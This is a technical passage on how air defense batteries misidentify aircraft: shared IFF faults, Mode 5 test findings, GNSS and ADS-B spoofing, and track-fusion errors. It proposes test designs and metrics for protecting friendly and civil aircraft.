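If testers assume that reply failures are independent, then the battery would almost never face a friendly aircraft that stays silent, and the test would understate the risk to such aircraft. Testers cannot detect this mistake from the failure rate per query, which is the same in every row, so they need to record how long real silences last.

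Identification software can make the same mistake. If attackers never reply and friends miss 5 percent of queries, one missed reply multiplies the odds that an aircraft is hostile rather than friendly by 20. Software that treats three missed replies as independent multiplies the odds by 8,000. In the case where 0.5 percent of transponders are dead, the correct factor is about 200.

Repeated queries still help against random noise, but the battery needs a different kind of check for other faults. An interrogator at another location can often reach an aircraft whose airframe blocks its antenna from the battery, and can also expose a fault in the battery's own interrogator. If the aircraft has the wrong key, more queries or interrogators won't help, but a civil code or a radio call might.

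Testers can reproduce these differences by connecting more than one battery to the same simulated aircraft. DOT&E reported that the Army acquired a second flight mission simulator for Patriot so that it could test two batteries at once with realistic numbers of targets. Neither battery should receive a reply from an aircraft whose transponder is dead, but a blocked antenna may stop replies to only one of them. If the simulators chose failures at random separately for each battery, one could wrongly receive replies from a dead transponder.

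### Faults with a shared cause

A single fault can also affect several aircraft. Suppose each fighter has a 1 percent chance of carrying the wrong key. If the errors are independent, the chance that all four aircraft in a formation have the wrong key is 1 in 100 million. If one technician loads all four from the same device, and the only possible error is a wrong key in that device, the chance is 1 in 100.

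Four friendly fighters flying together are in more danger when none of them replies than when only one fails to. A single silent fighter beside three that reply looks like a friend with a broken transponder, but four silent fighters flying toward a defended base look like a raid. A whole squadron can also fall silent mid-flight if the encryption key changes at a set hour and the squadron took off without the new one.

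Identification replies can disappear across a wide area at once. On 5 and 10 June 2014, aircraft vanished from air traffic control displays at centers in Vienna, Prague, Bratislava, Karlsruhe, Munich, Warsaw and Budapest, according to EASA's *Annual Safety Review 2014*. The Czech air navigation service described random outages lasting from tens of seconds to several minutes, according to Cyprus Mail's *Probe after dozens of aircraft vanish from European radars*.

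EASA traced the losses to excessive interrogation on 1030 MHz within 60 nautical miles of a point east-southeast of Prague. A transponder can answer only a limited number of interrogations per second, and the transponders affected were overloaded. EASA thought the source was most probably a system under test or in an unusual mode, and considered a military exercise very unlikely. Five makers of surveillance systems had sites in the area, according to an Associated Press report in Fox News' *European air traffic glitch blamed on radar overload* (2015). Estimates of the number of aircraft affected range from over a dozen to about 50.

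This matters for air defense because military interrogators use the same frequency. Several batteries interrogating the same aircraft could, in principle, cause some of the missing replies they observe. DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF)* names the general risk of overload as one of the first problems that test plans had to cover.

Concern for civil traffic has also limited testing. In late 2008, the Army could not test Mode 5 on Patriot because the Federal Aviation Administration worried about the interrogator's ability to transmit Mode S signals, according to DOT&E's *Patriot/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*. Disabling that ability resolved the concern. During ground tests in the same series, Patriot misclassified some targets and engaged some it should not have. DOT&E does not state whether any of these targets represented friendly aircraft.

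Interrogators can also share a fault. USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter in 2024. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the ship's crew as wrongly believing that its IFF worked. A Navy officer later said an IFF software problem existed "across the board", according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

To simulate shared faults, testers can draw the causes first and the replies last:

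1. Decide for each squadron whether it has the right key, and for each unit whether its interrogator works.
2. Decide for each aircraft whether its transponder works.
3. Add temporary silence from turns and overload, based on where the aircraft are.
4. Add random failures to the remaining queries.

The rates of these faults are hard to find. Maintenance records can show how often transponders break, but may miss a wrong key that someone corrects without recording it. Testers can run several plausible rates and check whether the battery's result changes.

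### What tests of Mode 4 and Mode 5 found

Public evidence points to serious failures in Mode 4 but includes few numbers. The Defense Science Board concluded in 2005 that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in Iraq and said that many training exercises had already shown the same weakness. It was puzzled that the problem "never garners enough resolve and support" for a robust fix. It recommended repairing Mode 4 and adding other protection, such as safe return corridors for aircraft.

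The public summary gives no failure rate and does not separate transponder faults from wrong keys or faulty interrogators, so testers cannot use it to set the rates in a simulation. It does show that a dangerous IFF problem can show up in exercises years before a war and remain unfixed.

Early Mode 5 equipment had serious problems too. The Navy planned a full operational test for July 2009, but replaced it with a smaller assessment because the Air Force's F-15s were not ready. DOT&E reported false targets, reliability below the required level, incompatibility with Aegis, and track identities swapped between targets. The equipment seems to have caused these swaps, whereas on the Vincennes an operator made the mistake.

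The full test took place in October and November 2011. Mode 5 performed significantly better than Mode 4, according to DOT&E's *Mark XIIA IFF*. Bad weather and technical problems cut the test short, so DOT&E couldn't fully assess Mode 5 under realistic conditions. It recorded no hardware or software failures, but found that the keys were difficult to load and that the anti-tamper features triggered too easily. Either problem could plausibly keep a friendly aircraft from replying even though its radio works.

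DOT&E also warned that poor integration with Aegis "could cause incorrect engagement decisions with potentially severe consequences". But the individual components had met their requirements, and the Navy approved full production in July 2012.

The joint exercise of June 2013 provided better evidence. DOT&E found no new deficiencies in Mode 5 itself. It judged the Mode 5 equipment interoperable on F-15 and F-16 fighters, several helicopters, Navy patrol aircraft and the Army's Sentinel radar. That list did not include Patriot or Aegis. Both still needed to improve their use of the final query before launch, and DOT&E required them to return for another joint test.

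Some command systems in the exercise also could not pass Mode 5 identifications directly over Link 16, the main American and allied data link, because they used different versions of the message standard. Analysts had to reconstruct the information afterward. A battery with a broken interrogator may depend on another unit to report that an aircraft is friendly, and it could not wait for that reconstruction.

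In a multinational trial, the Mode 5 interrogator on a NATO radar aircraft worked with all participants over six-hour combat scenarios, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. But the program's manager noted that vendors often interpret specifications "differently", so success with one set of equipment doesn't guarantee success with another.

In November 2017, the Army finished operational testing of later Patriot software meant to improve Mode 5 and reduce false tracks. All five live targets were ballistic or cruise missiles, and the Army had postponed a flight test against an aircraft target, according to DOT&E's *PAC-3*. The program also included simulator and interoperability tests, which could have covered friendly aircraft, but DOT&E still listed as unfinished its recommendation to test Patriot in joint exercises with large numbers of different aircraft.

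The following year's edition of DOT&E's *PAC-3* rates the new software as comparable to or better than the old, but reports continuing shortfalls in training and new problems with how operators interact with the system. A classified report contains the details. None of these public reports gives the share of Mode 5 queries that fail, so outsiders cannot tell how far the actual failure rate is from the 5 percent assumed above.

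In October 2026, BAE Systems announced that its new combined interrogator and transponder for the F-16 had received IFF certification (D'Urso, 2026, *BAE Systems’ New IFF System Moves Toward F-16 Integration*). Tests aboard the aircraft come next, and they matter because several of the problems in 2009 and 2011 appeared only when engineers connected Mode 5 to a larger system such as Aegis.

### What Mode 5 leaves unsolved

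Mode 5 addresses several of the identification faults but will not eliminate them all, even once every unit has a working version. The random delay separates overlapping replies, and the final query before launch can reach a transponder in standby. But that query cannot get a valid reply from a transponder that has no power or the wrong key, and a computer can still attach a valid reply to the wrong track.

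Mode 5 also identifies only some of the aircraft that an air defense must spare. DOT&E says it is meant to identify "friendly platforms equipped with an IFF transponder", and expects that identifying neutral and enemy aircraft will require other methods as well. Mode 5 does not identify airliners, or partner aircraft that lack the equipment or the current key.

Even perfect identification equipment on friendly aircraft would not make civil aircraft safer. In the earlier example of 100 tracks, 64 were silent: 60 civil aircraft, 2 of the 38 friendly ones and 2 hostile ones. If every friendly aircraft answered, the two that had been silent would be much safer. But 62 tracks would still be silent, including all 60 civil aircraft, and the chance that a silent track was hostile would rise only from 3.1 to 3.2 percent.

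A better identification system could increase the danger to aircraft it does not cover. Suppose the civil traffic has gone and 10 of the 38 friendly aircraft belong to a partner without Mode 5. The other 28 reply perfectly, which leaves 12 silent tracks, 10 of them friendly. A crew that has learned to expect a reply from every friend may assume all 12 are attackers.

Test reports should therefore give separate error rates for friends with working IFF, friends with faulty IFF, unequipped partners and civil aircraft. In this example, a battery that fires at 2 of the partner's aircraft and at no other friend has an error rate of about 5 percent for all friendly aircraft, but 20 percent for the partner's.

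## False identity and corrupted satellite navigation

An air defense loses information when a transponder fails, but it can also receive false information from radio broadcasts. An airliner with disrupted satellite navigation unintentionally broadcasts a wrong position. Someone with a transmitter can broadcast signals for an aircraft that does not exist. A military aircraft can pass as civilian by sending an airliner's code or following its route.

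On a display, each of these can look like an airliner behaving oddly. But the real airliner needs protection, firing at the invented aircraft would only waste a missile, and the disguised military aircraft may be about to attack. The word "spoofing" adds to the confusion because it covers both false satellite signals sent to an aircraft (GNSS spoofing) and false aircraft messages sent to receivers on the ground (ADS-B spoofing).

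### Why ADS-B can carry false data

An ADS-B position depends on two radio links. The first carries timing signals from satellites, which the aircraft's receiver uses to compute its position. These signals are weak when they arrive and mostly carry no proof of origin, although Europe's Galileo satellites recently began to offer it, as Strohmeier, Figuet and Monstein explain. A transmitter on the ground can jam the signals by drowning them out, or imitate them so that the receiver computes a false position.

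An aircraft broadcasts the position it gets from satellite navigation in ADS-B messages. These messages have no authentication, so a receiver cannot verify who sent them. *New Machine Learning Approaches for Intrusion Detection in ADS-B* (2025) distinguishes between altering a real aircraft's messages and injecting messages for an aircraft that does not exist.

Adding authentication would require changing the protocol, and therefore existing aircraft and traffic control systems, according to *Toward Realization of Low-Altitude Economy Networks* (2025). Authentication would make fake aircraft harder to create, but an airliner whose own receiver had computed the wrong position would still broadcast that position with a valid signature.

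### Interference in 2025 and 2026

Aviation bodies agree that interference has grown. EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a July bulletin, reports that it has become more intense, more sophisticated and more severe in its effects. EASA names the southern and eastern Mediterranean, the Black Sea, the Middle East, the Baltic and the Arctic as the main areas.

The worldwide figures in the table come from *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) by IATA, the airlines' trade association, which uses data recorded aboard its members' aircraft. The Baltic and Gulf figures come from the Swiss company SkAI Data Services, as reported in MDZ's *Tu avión se desvía 1.000 millas*. The North Sea figure comes from LBC's *Russian warship suspected of jamming GPS on 140 flights off UK coast*.

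| Area | Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | GPS losses per 1,000 flights | 39.9 in 2023; 56.1 in 2024 | 57.1 in 2025 (provisional) |
| Baltic region | Spoofing cases | 17,243 in 2024 | 59,447 in 2025 |
| Persian Gulf | Flights reporting spoofing | 14 in January 2026; 99 in February | 5,381 in March 2026 |
| North Sea, eastern England and the Netherlands | Flights that lost GPS in one 20-minute burst | – | About 140 on 9 November 2026 |

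The jump in the Gulf followed the start of the American and Israeli war against Iran on 28 February. MDZ reports that more than 800 flights a day are affected worldwide, and *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) reports about 900. Both figures come from SkAI, so neither independently confirms the other.

IATA's loss rate probably understates the danger to an air defense's picture of the aircraft around it. The rate counts lost signals, but a receiver that accepts false signals still produces a position, though a false one. The loss rate rose by 43 percent from 2023 to 2025, while spoofing incidents reported to IATA rose by 193 percent, according to Engineering News' *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation*. Some of the increase in spoofing incidents may come from more diligent reporting.

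Pilots' reports are incomplete too. On 9 November, about 40 of the affected aircraft were in or near British-controlled airspace, yet Britain's air traffic control provider received no reports of interference, according to LBC. An air defense that relies on such reports for warnings would have missed the event.

The effects can also last long after an aircraft leaves the area. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover, enough time for an airliner to cover about 450 kilometers. In August 2024, a United Airlines flight from New Delhi encountered spoofing near the Black Sea, and its GPS position drifted from its true position for the rest of the journey. The aircraft landed safely at Newark while its data placed it in the Atlantic, according to GPS World's *GNSS spoofing threatens airline safety, alarming pilots and aviation officials*.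 Testers therefore should not limit this fault to batteries near a known jammer.

IATA identifies armed forces as the largest source of deliberate interference, and some of them may be interfering to defend themselves. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* suggests that Gulf states may have disrupted satellite navigation along their own shores to divert Iranian-designed drones. An air defense that does this could corrupt the civil broadcasts it uses to recognize airliners. If a force plans to jam during a raid, its tests should include the effects on civil traffic, especially because airliners can encounter interference and live missiles on the same flight, as Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243 did in 2024.

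### Checking a broadcast against other evidence

*A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026) describes how independent sensors can expose false messages. The table applies several such checks to air defense. Its contents are inferred from how the equipment works.

| Check | Airliner with disturbed GNSS | Invented aircraft | Military aircraft posing as an airliner |
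|---|---|---|---|
| Radar echo | Away from the broadcast position | None | At the broadcast position |
| Location from arrival times | Matches the radar echo | Matches the hidden transmitter | Matches the broadcast position |
| Physical plausibility | Fails after a jump; may pass during a slow drift | Depends on the invented path | Passes |
| Flight plan | Matches a real flight | Matches none, or copies a real flight | Matches none, or copies a real flight |
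| Nearby aircraft | Often disturbed too | Usually normal | Usually normal |

Several receivers with synchronized clocks can locate a transmitter from the differences in when the same message reaches them. Radio signals travel about 300 meters per microsecond, so if a message reaches one receiver 10 microseconds before another, the transmitter must be about 3 kilometers closer to the first. Each further pair of receivers narrows down its position. The method does not use the position stated in the message, so a false position does not affect the result. However, it needs several receivers within reach of the signal, which is harder to arrange for aircraft at low altitude.

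A battery's own IFF interrogator provides a simpler check. It measures an aircraft's distance by the delay of the reply and its bearing by the direction of the beam. Neither measurement uses GNSS, so an airliner with disturbed navigation will still appear at its true position.

A military aircraft that sends a civil code from its true position will pass every position check, so neither method exposes it. The battery needs other evidence, such as a radar echo whose engine pattern doesn't match the claimed aircraft, or a report from an air traffic controller who has never spoken to the flight. If the aircraft has copied the identity of a real flight, two tracks may carry that identity at once, and a system that labels both hostile would misidentify the real airliner.

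### False alarms from plausibility checks

Some false positions are easy to detect because they imply movement that is impossible for a jet. In May 2026, a Royal Air Force jet carrying the British defense secretary was flying over Estonia when its broadcast position suddenly moved 300 kilometers, into Russia. According to MDZ, the data showed it flying at 11 kilometers per hour over a lake near St. Petersburg. An air defense system that relied on the broadcast would have placed a friendly aircraft inside potentially hostile territory.

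Simple checks for impossible movement produce many false alarms. *Track-Consistency-Based GNSS RFI Monitoring Using Crowdsourced ADS-B Sensor Networks* (Park, Lee and Son, 2026) documents this problem in 607 million ADS-B reports from Northeast Asia. Park and colleagues first selected every report that implied a speed above 650 meters per second, more than twice an airliner's. Many of these apparent jumps came from inaccurate clocks in volunteers' receivers, so they fitted a curve through neighboring reports from the same aircraft and kept a suspicious report only if it was far from both the curve and the previous report. They then looked for clusters of at least two affected aircraft.

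The researchers had no independent record of when interference took place, so they compared their results with an official notice that warned pilots of unreliable GPS in South Korea's Incheon region from 29 December 2025.

| Result | 1–28 December, before the notice | 29 December–31 January, notice in force |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft in the data | 6,210 | 6,402 |
| Aircraft that failed the speed check | 1,652 | 2,932 |
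| Aircraft with a confirmed anomaly | 60 | 1,228 |
| Clusters found by the full method | 0 | 250 |
| Clusters found by an earlier method | 56 | 47 |

In the quiet period, the speed check flagged only about one report in 48,000, but each aircraft sends thousands of reports, so about 27 percent of aircraft failed at least once. Adding the curve check reduced that share to about 1 percent, or 60 aircraft. Some of these may have had real navigation faults, so 1 percent is more likely to overstate the false-alarm rate than to understate it. Testers should ask for false-alarm rates per aircraft, because one bad label at the wrong moment can cause a wrongful engagement.

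The method found no clusters in 28 days, which is encouraging, but by the 3/n rule it could still produce a false one as often as about once every nine days, assuming the days were independent. Requiring an implied speed of 650 meters per second helps keep false alarms low, but it also excludes positions that drift slowly, so they never reach the later checks.

Park and colleagues also examined the quality indicators that aircraft broadcast with their positions. During the notice period, more than 99 percent of the confirmed false positions had good indicator values, so a battery cannot accept a position merely because its indicators are good. This does not show that the indicators miss jamming, because the method finds only aircraft that kept broadcasting a position.

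### Corrupting each source consistently

To simulate disturbed navigation, the design proposed below gives each simulated aircraft two positions: its true position and the one its navigation system calculates. This avoids the unrealistic contradictions that can arise from the simplest method, which is to change only the airliner's ADS-B position.

Radar echoes, the interrogator's measurements and the arrival times at ground receivers should match the aircraft's true position, while the ADS-B message and the cockpit map should show the position computed from the corrupted satellite signals. A pilot who reads a position off that map over the radio will unknowingly repeat the error, so a radio call may seem to confirm a false broadcast. Pressure altitude should stay correct because it comes from air pressure rather than satellites.

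Interference can also change an aircraft's actual path. EASA lists uncommanded turns and departures from the assigned route among its effects. False terrain warnings have caused some crews to climb steeply without coordinating with controllers. A scenario that changes only the broadcast position would therefore omit some of the most dangerous cases, in which radar correctly shows an airliner turning or climbing for no visible reason.

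The interference should affect several aircraft in an area, but not all of them. Park and colleagues found false positions on 6 of 14 aircraft in one cluster on 5 January 2026. If testers disturb all traffic equally, the air defense gets an unrealistically clear sign of interference. Some aircraft should also keep their errors after leaving the area, and most spoofed aircraft should still report good values for their quality indicators.

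An invented aircraft does not need a true position, but the transmitter broadcasting its signal does, because the signal's arrival times depend on where the transmitter is. For a disguised military aircraft, the true and computed positions should agree and only the identity should be false.

*SpoofTrackBench* (2025), a similar tool built by civil researchers, adds three kinds of false detections to simulated radar tracking of drones: detections that drift steadily from the real aircraft, ghosts with no aircraft behind them, and mirror images of real ones. Testers can set how often each kind occurs and rerun a test with the same random conditions. Air defense testers would also have to record whether a real, benign aircraft is present, since a system can correctly detect false data and still fire at an airliner.

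### An example of a drifting broadcast

In a hypothetical test, an airliner flies at 240 meters per second along the centerline of an airway 20 kilometers wide. GNSS spoofing moves its broadcast position sideways toward a defended port at 20 meters per second, while the aircraft stays on the centerline. Without spoofing, the radar and broadcast positions differ by random errors with a standard deviation of 300 meters in each horizontal direction.

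| Time after the drift begins | Gap between radar and broadcast | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.6 km | None, since ordinary errors could explain it |
| 1 minute 15 seconds | 1.5 km | Lower trust in the broadcast position and compare other aircraft |
| 2 minutes 30 seconds | 3 km | Keep one track, using the radar position and the civil code |
| 8 minutes 20 seconds | 10 km | Do not treat the broadcast's exit from the airway as the airliner's |

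A plausibility check alone would not detect this drift, because the broadcast shows a speed of about 241 meters per second and a course change of less than 5 degrees, both normal for an airliner. To detect the drift, the battery has to compare the broadcast with its radar.

A higher threshold for distrust reduces false alarms but delays detection. Suppose the battery compares the positions every 5 seconds for 10 minutes, and the errors are independent and normally distributed. With a threshold of 900 meters, it would detect the drift after about 45 seconds, but would also raise at least one false alarm for about 74 percent of undisturbed airliners. With a threshold of 1,500 meters, detection would take about 75 seconds, and only about 1 in 2,200 undisturbed airliners would cause a false alarm. Real errors often persist from one comparison to the next, so testers would need to measure them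 before choosing a threshold.

A false alarm about an airliner's broadcast position does little harm if the system merely stops using that position, but it could kill everyone aboard if the system labels the track hostile. The test should therefore record changes in the system's trust in the broadcast separately from changes in how it identifies the aircraft. A system passes if it relies less on the broadcast and keeps the airliner labeled neutral, or at worst unknown, while it gathers more evidence.

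Software could also display the airliner as two aircraft. If it links a broadcast only to echoes within 3 kilometers, then after two and a half minutes the display will show an echo on the airway with no ADS-B identity and a broadcast position moving toward the port with no echo. The system might label either one hostile. A missile fired at the empty position could home in on the real airliner nearby, as one did on Flight 1812 after missing its target drone.

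In a second version, the false position drifts away from the port instead, and the autopilot relies on it. To keep the computed position on the airway's centerline, the autopilot steers the real aircraft off the airway toward the port. Radar then shows an aircraft approaching the port while its broadcast shows normal flight. An attacker sending a false broadcast might look the same. The air defense crew could ask air traffic control to give the pilot a compass heading away from the port. A pilot can follow a heading without GNSS, and an attacker who obeyed it would no longer be approaching.

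### Civil identity as cover

Air defenses have good reason not to fully trust civil data. In 1988, Iranian military aircraft over the Gulf used IFF modes 1, 2 and 3 and sometimes flew civil routes. Iraqi aircraft also used the air routes to and from attacks on ships, according to the Department of Defense investigation. *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025) warns that false ADS-B messages could let an enemy appear friendly to a ground station.

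The investigation does not record how often military aircraft followed civil routes, and they did not always pose as civilian aircraft. On 18 April 1988, for example, Iranian F-4s that threatened American ships sent no IFF replies. A change of code did not always indicate deception either, since airliners also changed modes and codes while crossing the Gulf.

Being on a commercial route was weak evidence that an aircraft was civil. Eighteen routes covered at least half of the Gulf's navigable waters, so an aircraft at a random position had at least an even chance of being inside one. Even if airliners were nearly always on a route, being on one could at most double the odds that an aircraft was civil.

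Distrusting broadcasts can also cause errors, because a mismatch between an aircraft's radar and broadcast positions is a poor sign of hostile intent. Suppose 500 airliners pass a battery each day, interference makes 2 percent of them broadcast false positions, and one attacker a month poses as an airliner. A system that labels every aircraft with conflicting positions hostile will mislabel about 300 airliners a month. It will still miss the attacker if the attacker broadcasts its true position. An attacker could broadcast a false position instead, but the broadcast would then no longer make its radar echo look civilian.

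A better rule would place less trust in the broadcast when sources conflict, and would require separate evidence of hostility before firing. If the sources agreed, the battery would treat the aircraft as less suspicious but not permanently safe, and would keep monitoring it for a turn toward the port.

Whether a battery can safely wait depends partly on distance. If an airway passes 20 kilometers from the port, a disguised attacker that turns toward the port at 250 meters per second needs 80 seconds to arrive. A battery that can decide and intercept within 30 seconds has time to check the aircraft's identity after the turn. But the attacker might not need to turn. In 1988, Iran had Maverick missiles with a range of up to 13 nautical miles, or 24 kilometers, so an aircraft carrying one could have fired at the port from the airway.

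In that situation, waiting for a suspicious maneuver will not protect the port, and firing at every doubtful aircraft will endanger airliners. Moving the airway or closing it during an attack would reduce both risks, but the battery's crew usually cannot order either. Testers can run the same traffic with the airway 10, 20, 30 and 40 kilometers from the port to find the distance at which the system can stop disguised attackers without firing at airliners.

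## Track, data-link and altitude errors

In the drifting-broadcast example, the battery could trust its radar because the radar was accurate. But radars, clocks and data links can also produce errors without any interference, and these can give a benign aircraft the wrong position, altitude or label. The risk is greatest when an air defense combines reports from several units.

### How several reports become one track

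Suppose a battery's radar, a ship and a radar aircraft all detect the same airliner. Software combines their reports in four steps:

1. It aligns the reports by converting them to common coordinates and a common time. The ship measures distance and bearing from a moving deck, so this step needs the ship's exact position and heading.
2. It predicts the current position of each track and sets a region around it, called a gate. It ignores reports outside the gate.
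3. It associates reports with tracks, which requires a choice if two reports fall inside one gate or one report falls inside two.
4. It updates each track by moving it toward the chosen report. A report that fits no track starts a new one.

Units can share either their radar measurements or their finished tracks. *The Single Integrated Air Picture* (Masinsin, 2000) explains that the US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) pools measurements from many radars. On Link 16, units exchange finished tracks, which may already contain association errors when another unit compares them with its own.

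The gate test uses a statistical distance, d² = νᵀS⁻¹ν, where ν is the difference between the reported and predicted positions and S is a matrix that describes how large that difference normally is in each direction. If the errors in two directions are independent, the formula becomes d² = (x/σx)² + (y/σy)², where x and y are the differences in each direction and σx and σy are their standard deviations. If the errors are also normally distributed, a gate set at 9.21 wrongly rejects 1 percent of the reports that belong to the track.

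In a hypothetical example, an airliner and a hostile fighter cross at different heights, and the radar does not measure height. The combined error in the predicted and measured positions has a standard deviation of 0.5 kilometers in each direction. At one scan, the software predicts that the fighter is 0.8 kilometers north of the airliner. The radar receives two echoes, 0.3 and 0.5 kilometers north of the airliner's predicted position.

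| | First echo (0.3 km) | Second echo (0.5 km) |
|---|---|---|
| d² from the airliner's track | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| d² from the fighter's track | 1.00 | 0.36 |

All four values are far below 9.21, so both echoes fit both tracks. The total is 0.72 if the first echo is assigned to the airliner and the second to the fighter, and 2.00 if they are swapped. Software that minimizes the total will therefore choose the first pairing. But that pairing is only e^((2.00 − 0.72)/2), or about 1.9, times as likely as the other, so the software would be wrong about a third of the time.

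One wrong match does not always swap the tracks, because later echoes may correct it. The risk depends heavily on the angle at which the aircraft cross. If both fly at 250 meters per second and cross at right angles, they are within 0.8 kilometers of each other for less than 5 seconds, or at most one scan of a radar that turns every 10 seconds. If they cross at 10 degrees, they stay that close for about 37 seconds, so the software could mismatch their echoes on three or four scans. After a swap, the "neutral" track follows the fighter and the "hostile" track follows the airliner.

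Some trackers keep both pairings open for several scans, until later echoes make one more likely. This reduces swaps but takes longer, and a battery may have to decide before the tracker has settled on a pairing.

### Misaligned radars and wrong clocks

If a crew sets a radar's north reference one degree off, every bearing will be one degree off too. This shifts an aircraft's reported position sideways by its distance from the radar times the tangent of one degree, which is about 0.0175. At 100 nautical miles, the shift is about 1.75 nautical miles, or 3.2 kilometers.

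Suppose a second, correctly aligned radar already tracks an airliner at that distance. With the 0.5-kilometer standard deviation used above, the misaligned report has a d² of about 42, so it falls outside the gate and starts a second track, making one airliner appear as two aircraft. At 25 nautical miles, the displacement is only 0.8 kilometers and d² is 2.6, so the software will usually combine the reports correctly. The misaligned report starts to fall outside the gate at about 47 nautical miles, so a test with airliners only near the radar would miss the fault.

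A battery that receives no outside data has nothing to check its bearings against, so it could miss an error as large as the 107 degrees that Iran reported for the battery that shot down Flight 752.

Software can estimate radar misalignment by comparing the positions that two radars give for many aircraft. ADS-B positions from airliners are another convenient reference, but GNSS interference could shift many of them in the same direction. The software might then wrongly adjust a radar that was properly aligned, so testers should try misalignment and GNSS interference together.

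Clock errors shift an aircraft's reported position along its path. If one unit's clock is 5 seconds off, an airliner flying at 240 meters per second appears 1.2 kilometers ahead of or behind its true position, and a light aircraft flying at 50 meters per second appears 250 meters off.

A late data-link message has a similar effect, because the airliner flies more than 14 kilometers in one minute. If the message carries the correct time, software can estimate where the aircraft is now, but only by assuming it has not turned.

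### Putting the errors into a test

The injection methods in the table are proposals. Each one changes what the tracking software receives and leaves the software to form the track.

| Error | Effect on a benign aircraft | How to inject it |
|---|---|---|
| Two tracks for one aircraft | An airliner gains a false companion, perhaps without a civil code | Offset one of two radars until the software forms a second track |
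| One track for two aircraft | An airliner shares the label of an aircraft near it | Fly two aircraft too close together for the radar to separate, then part them |
| Swapped labels | An airliner becomes "hostile" and an attacker "neutral" | Cross two aircraft at a shallow angle and remove some echoes |
| Changed track number | An airliner may lose the label attached to its old number | Hide it behind terrain for a minute, then restore its echoes |
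| Reused track number | A question about the airliner brings up another aircraft's data | Have another unit take the number soon after it becomes free |
| Stale data-link report | An airliner appears at an old position, or straight ahead when it has turned | Delay or drop messages, with and without correct times |
| Clock error | An airliner appears too far forward or back | Shift one unit's clock by several seconds |
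| Sensor misalignment | An airliner appears to one side of its route | Add one degree to every bearing from one radar |
| Altitude lost | Nothing distinguishes a cruising airliner from a low-flying aircraft | Remove its Mode C replies and use a radar that does not measure height |
| Altitude taken from another aircraft | An airliner in level flight seems to dive or climb | Place two aircraft in one interrogator beam at similar distances |

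Some forces deliberately use one track for a formation and record the number of aircraft in it, so a single track for two aircraft is not always an error. The practice becomes dangerous when the software includes a nearby airliner in the formation's track.

Drawing these errors directly on the finished air picture is easier for testers, but it requires them to guess what the software does with bad data. Suppose the altitude of an aircraft at 5,000 feet is wrongly attached to an airliner at 33,000 feet. Software that checks for impossible changes may reject the new value. Software that smooths the change over a minute will show a descent of 28,000 feet per minute, which for an airliner at normal speed is a dive of about 30 degrees and looks like an attack. A tester who types 5,000 feet onto the display would miss this difference between the two systems.

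Drawn errors also tend to omit the side effects of a real fault. A misaligned radar displaces every aircraft it detects, by more at long range, and may also create double tracks and change track numbers. A tester who draws one double track leaves out the pattern that could help a crew recognize the cause. Drawn errors are still useful for testing how people react, especially if testers copy them from recordings of real faults. Drawn errors would not reproduce the false report of a descent in 1988, because the altitude data were correct.

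Testers can rehearse some of these errors cheaply with civil tools. The 2025 Stone Soup study simulated detections of British air traffic from two fixed points. Using the same setup, testers could rotate the bearings from one point by a degree and record where single aircraft begin to appear as two tracks. The result would apply only to that tracking software, so they would have to repeat the test on the software the battery uses.

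### Measuring the shared air picture

The American Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP) program aimed to give every aircraft exactly one track, shared by all units. *Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP) Attributes Version 2.0* (SIAP System Engineering Task Force, 2003) defines eight measures of how close a force comes to this goal.

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Aircraft with at least one track, divided by all aircraft |
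| Clarity | Tracks per tracked aircraft (ideally 1), and the share of tracks with no aircraft behind them |
| Continuity | Track-number changes per unit of tracking time, and the longest time under one number as a share of the flight |
| Kinematic accuracy | Root-mean-square error in position and in velocity |
| Identification completeness | Tracked aircraft with a label other than "unknown" or "pending", divided by all tracked aircraft |
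| Identification correctness | Correctly labeled aircraft, divided by all tracked aircraft |
| Identification clarity | Share of tracked aircraft that have both a correct and an incorrect label |
| Commonality | Tracks that all units hold with the same number, position and label, divided by tracks that any unit holds |

If an airliner is on radar for 40 minutes and its track number changes once, after 30 minutes, the rate is one track number change per 40 minutes, and the longest segment under a single number covers 75 percent of the time on radar.

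The Task Force takes these measurements from the data each unit can display after its software has combined radar and data-link reports, so they include the tracking software's errors. The Task Force also scores identification separately for friendly, hostile and neutral aircraft, so poor results for airliners are visible even when results for friendly aircraft are good.

The measures do not directly show how much danger an airliner is in. Under the Task Force's example rules, labeling an airliner "friend" is as incorrect as labeling it "hostile". If an airliner has two tracks, one "neutral" and one "hostile", its identification counts as ambiguous rather than incorrect, although a missile fired at the hostile track would head for the airliner. Identification clarity would detect this, but according to Fairbairn (2006), it was a performance measure without an approved requirement, as were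 commonality and kinematic accuracy.

The default rules for commonality also allow altitudes to differ by 20,000 feet, so an airliner could appear at 30,000 feet on one ship and 12,000 on another and still count as part of a common picture.

Averaging over time hides short errors. Suppose an exercise tracks 100 aircraft for three hours, and the system labels one airliner hostile for 30 seconds but makes no other mistakes. Identification correctness is then 99.997 percent, yet 30 seconds may be long enough for a battery to fire. Testers should also report how many benign aircraft ever received a hostile label, and the longest time any of them kept it.

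Live civil traffic complicates the scoring. The Task Force notes that when airliners outside the testers' control are nearby, testers cannot always tell whether a track is false or belongs to an aircraft they did not know about. A test with realistic traffic therefore needs its own record of which aircraft were in the sky.

### What exercises and operations found

Public results from tests of shared air pictures are mostly descriptive. Masinsin rated the American forces' performance in the 1999 ASCIET exercise on a traffic-light scale because the underlying figures were classified, so outsiders cannot check the ratings. Clarity and the continuity of identification were rated red, meaning significant harm to the mission, and completeness was rated yellow. Masinsin reports that double tracks were common, and that track swaps and wrong matches caused friendly tracks to join hostile groups.

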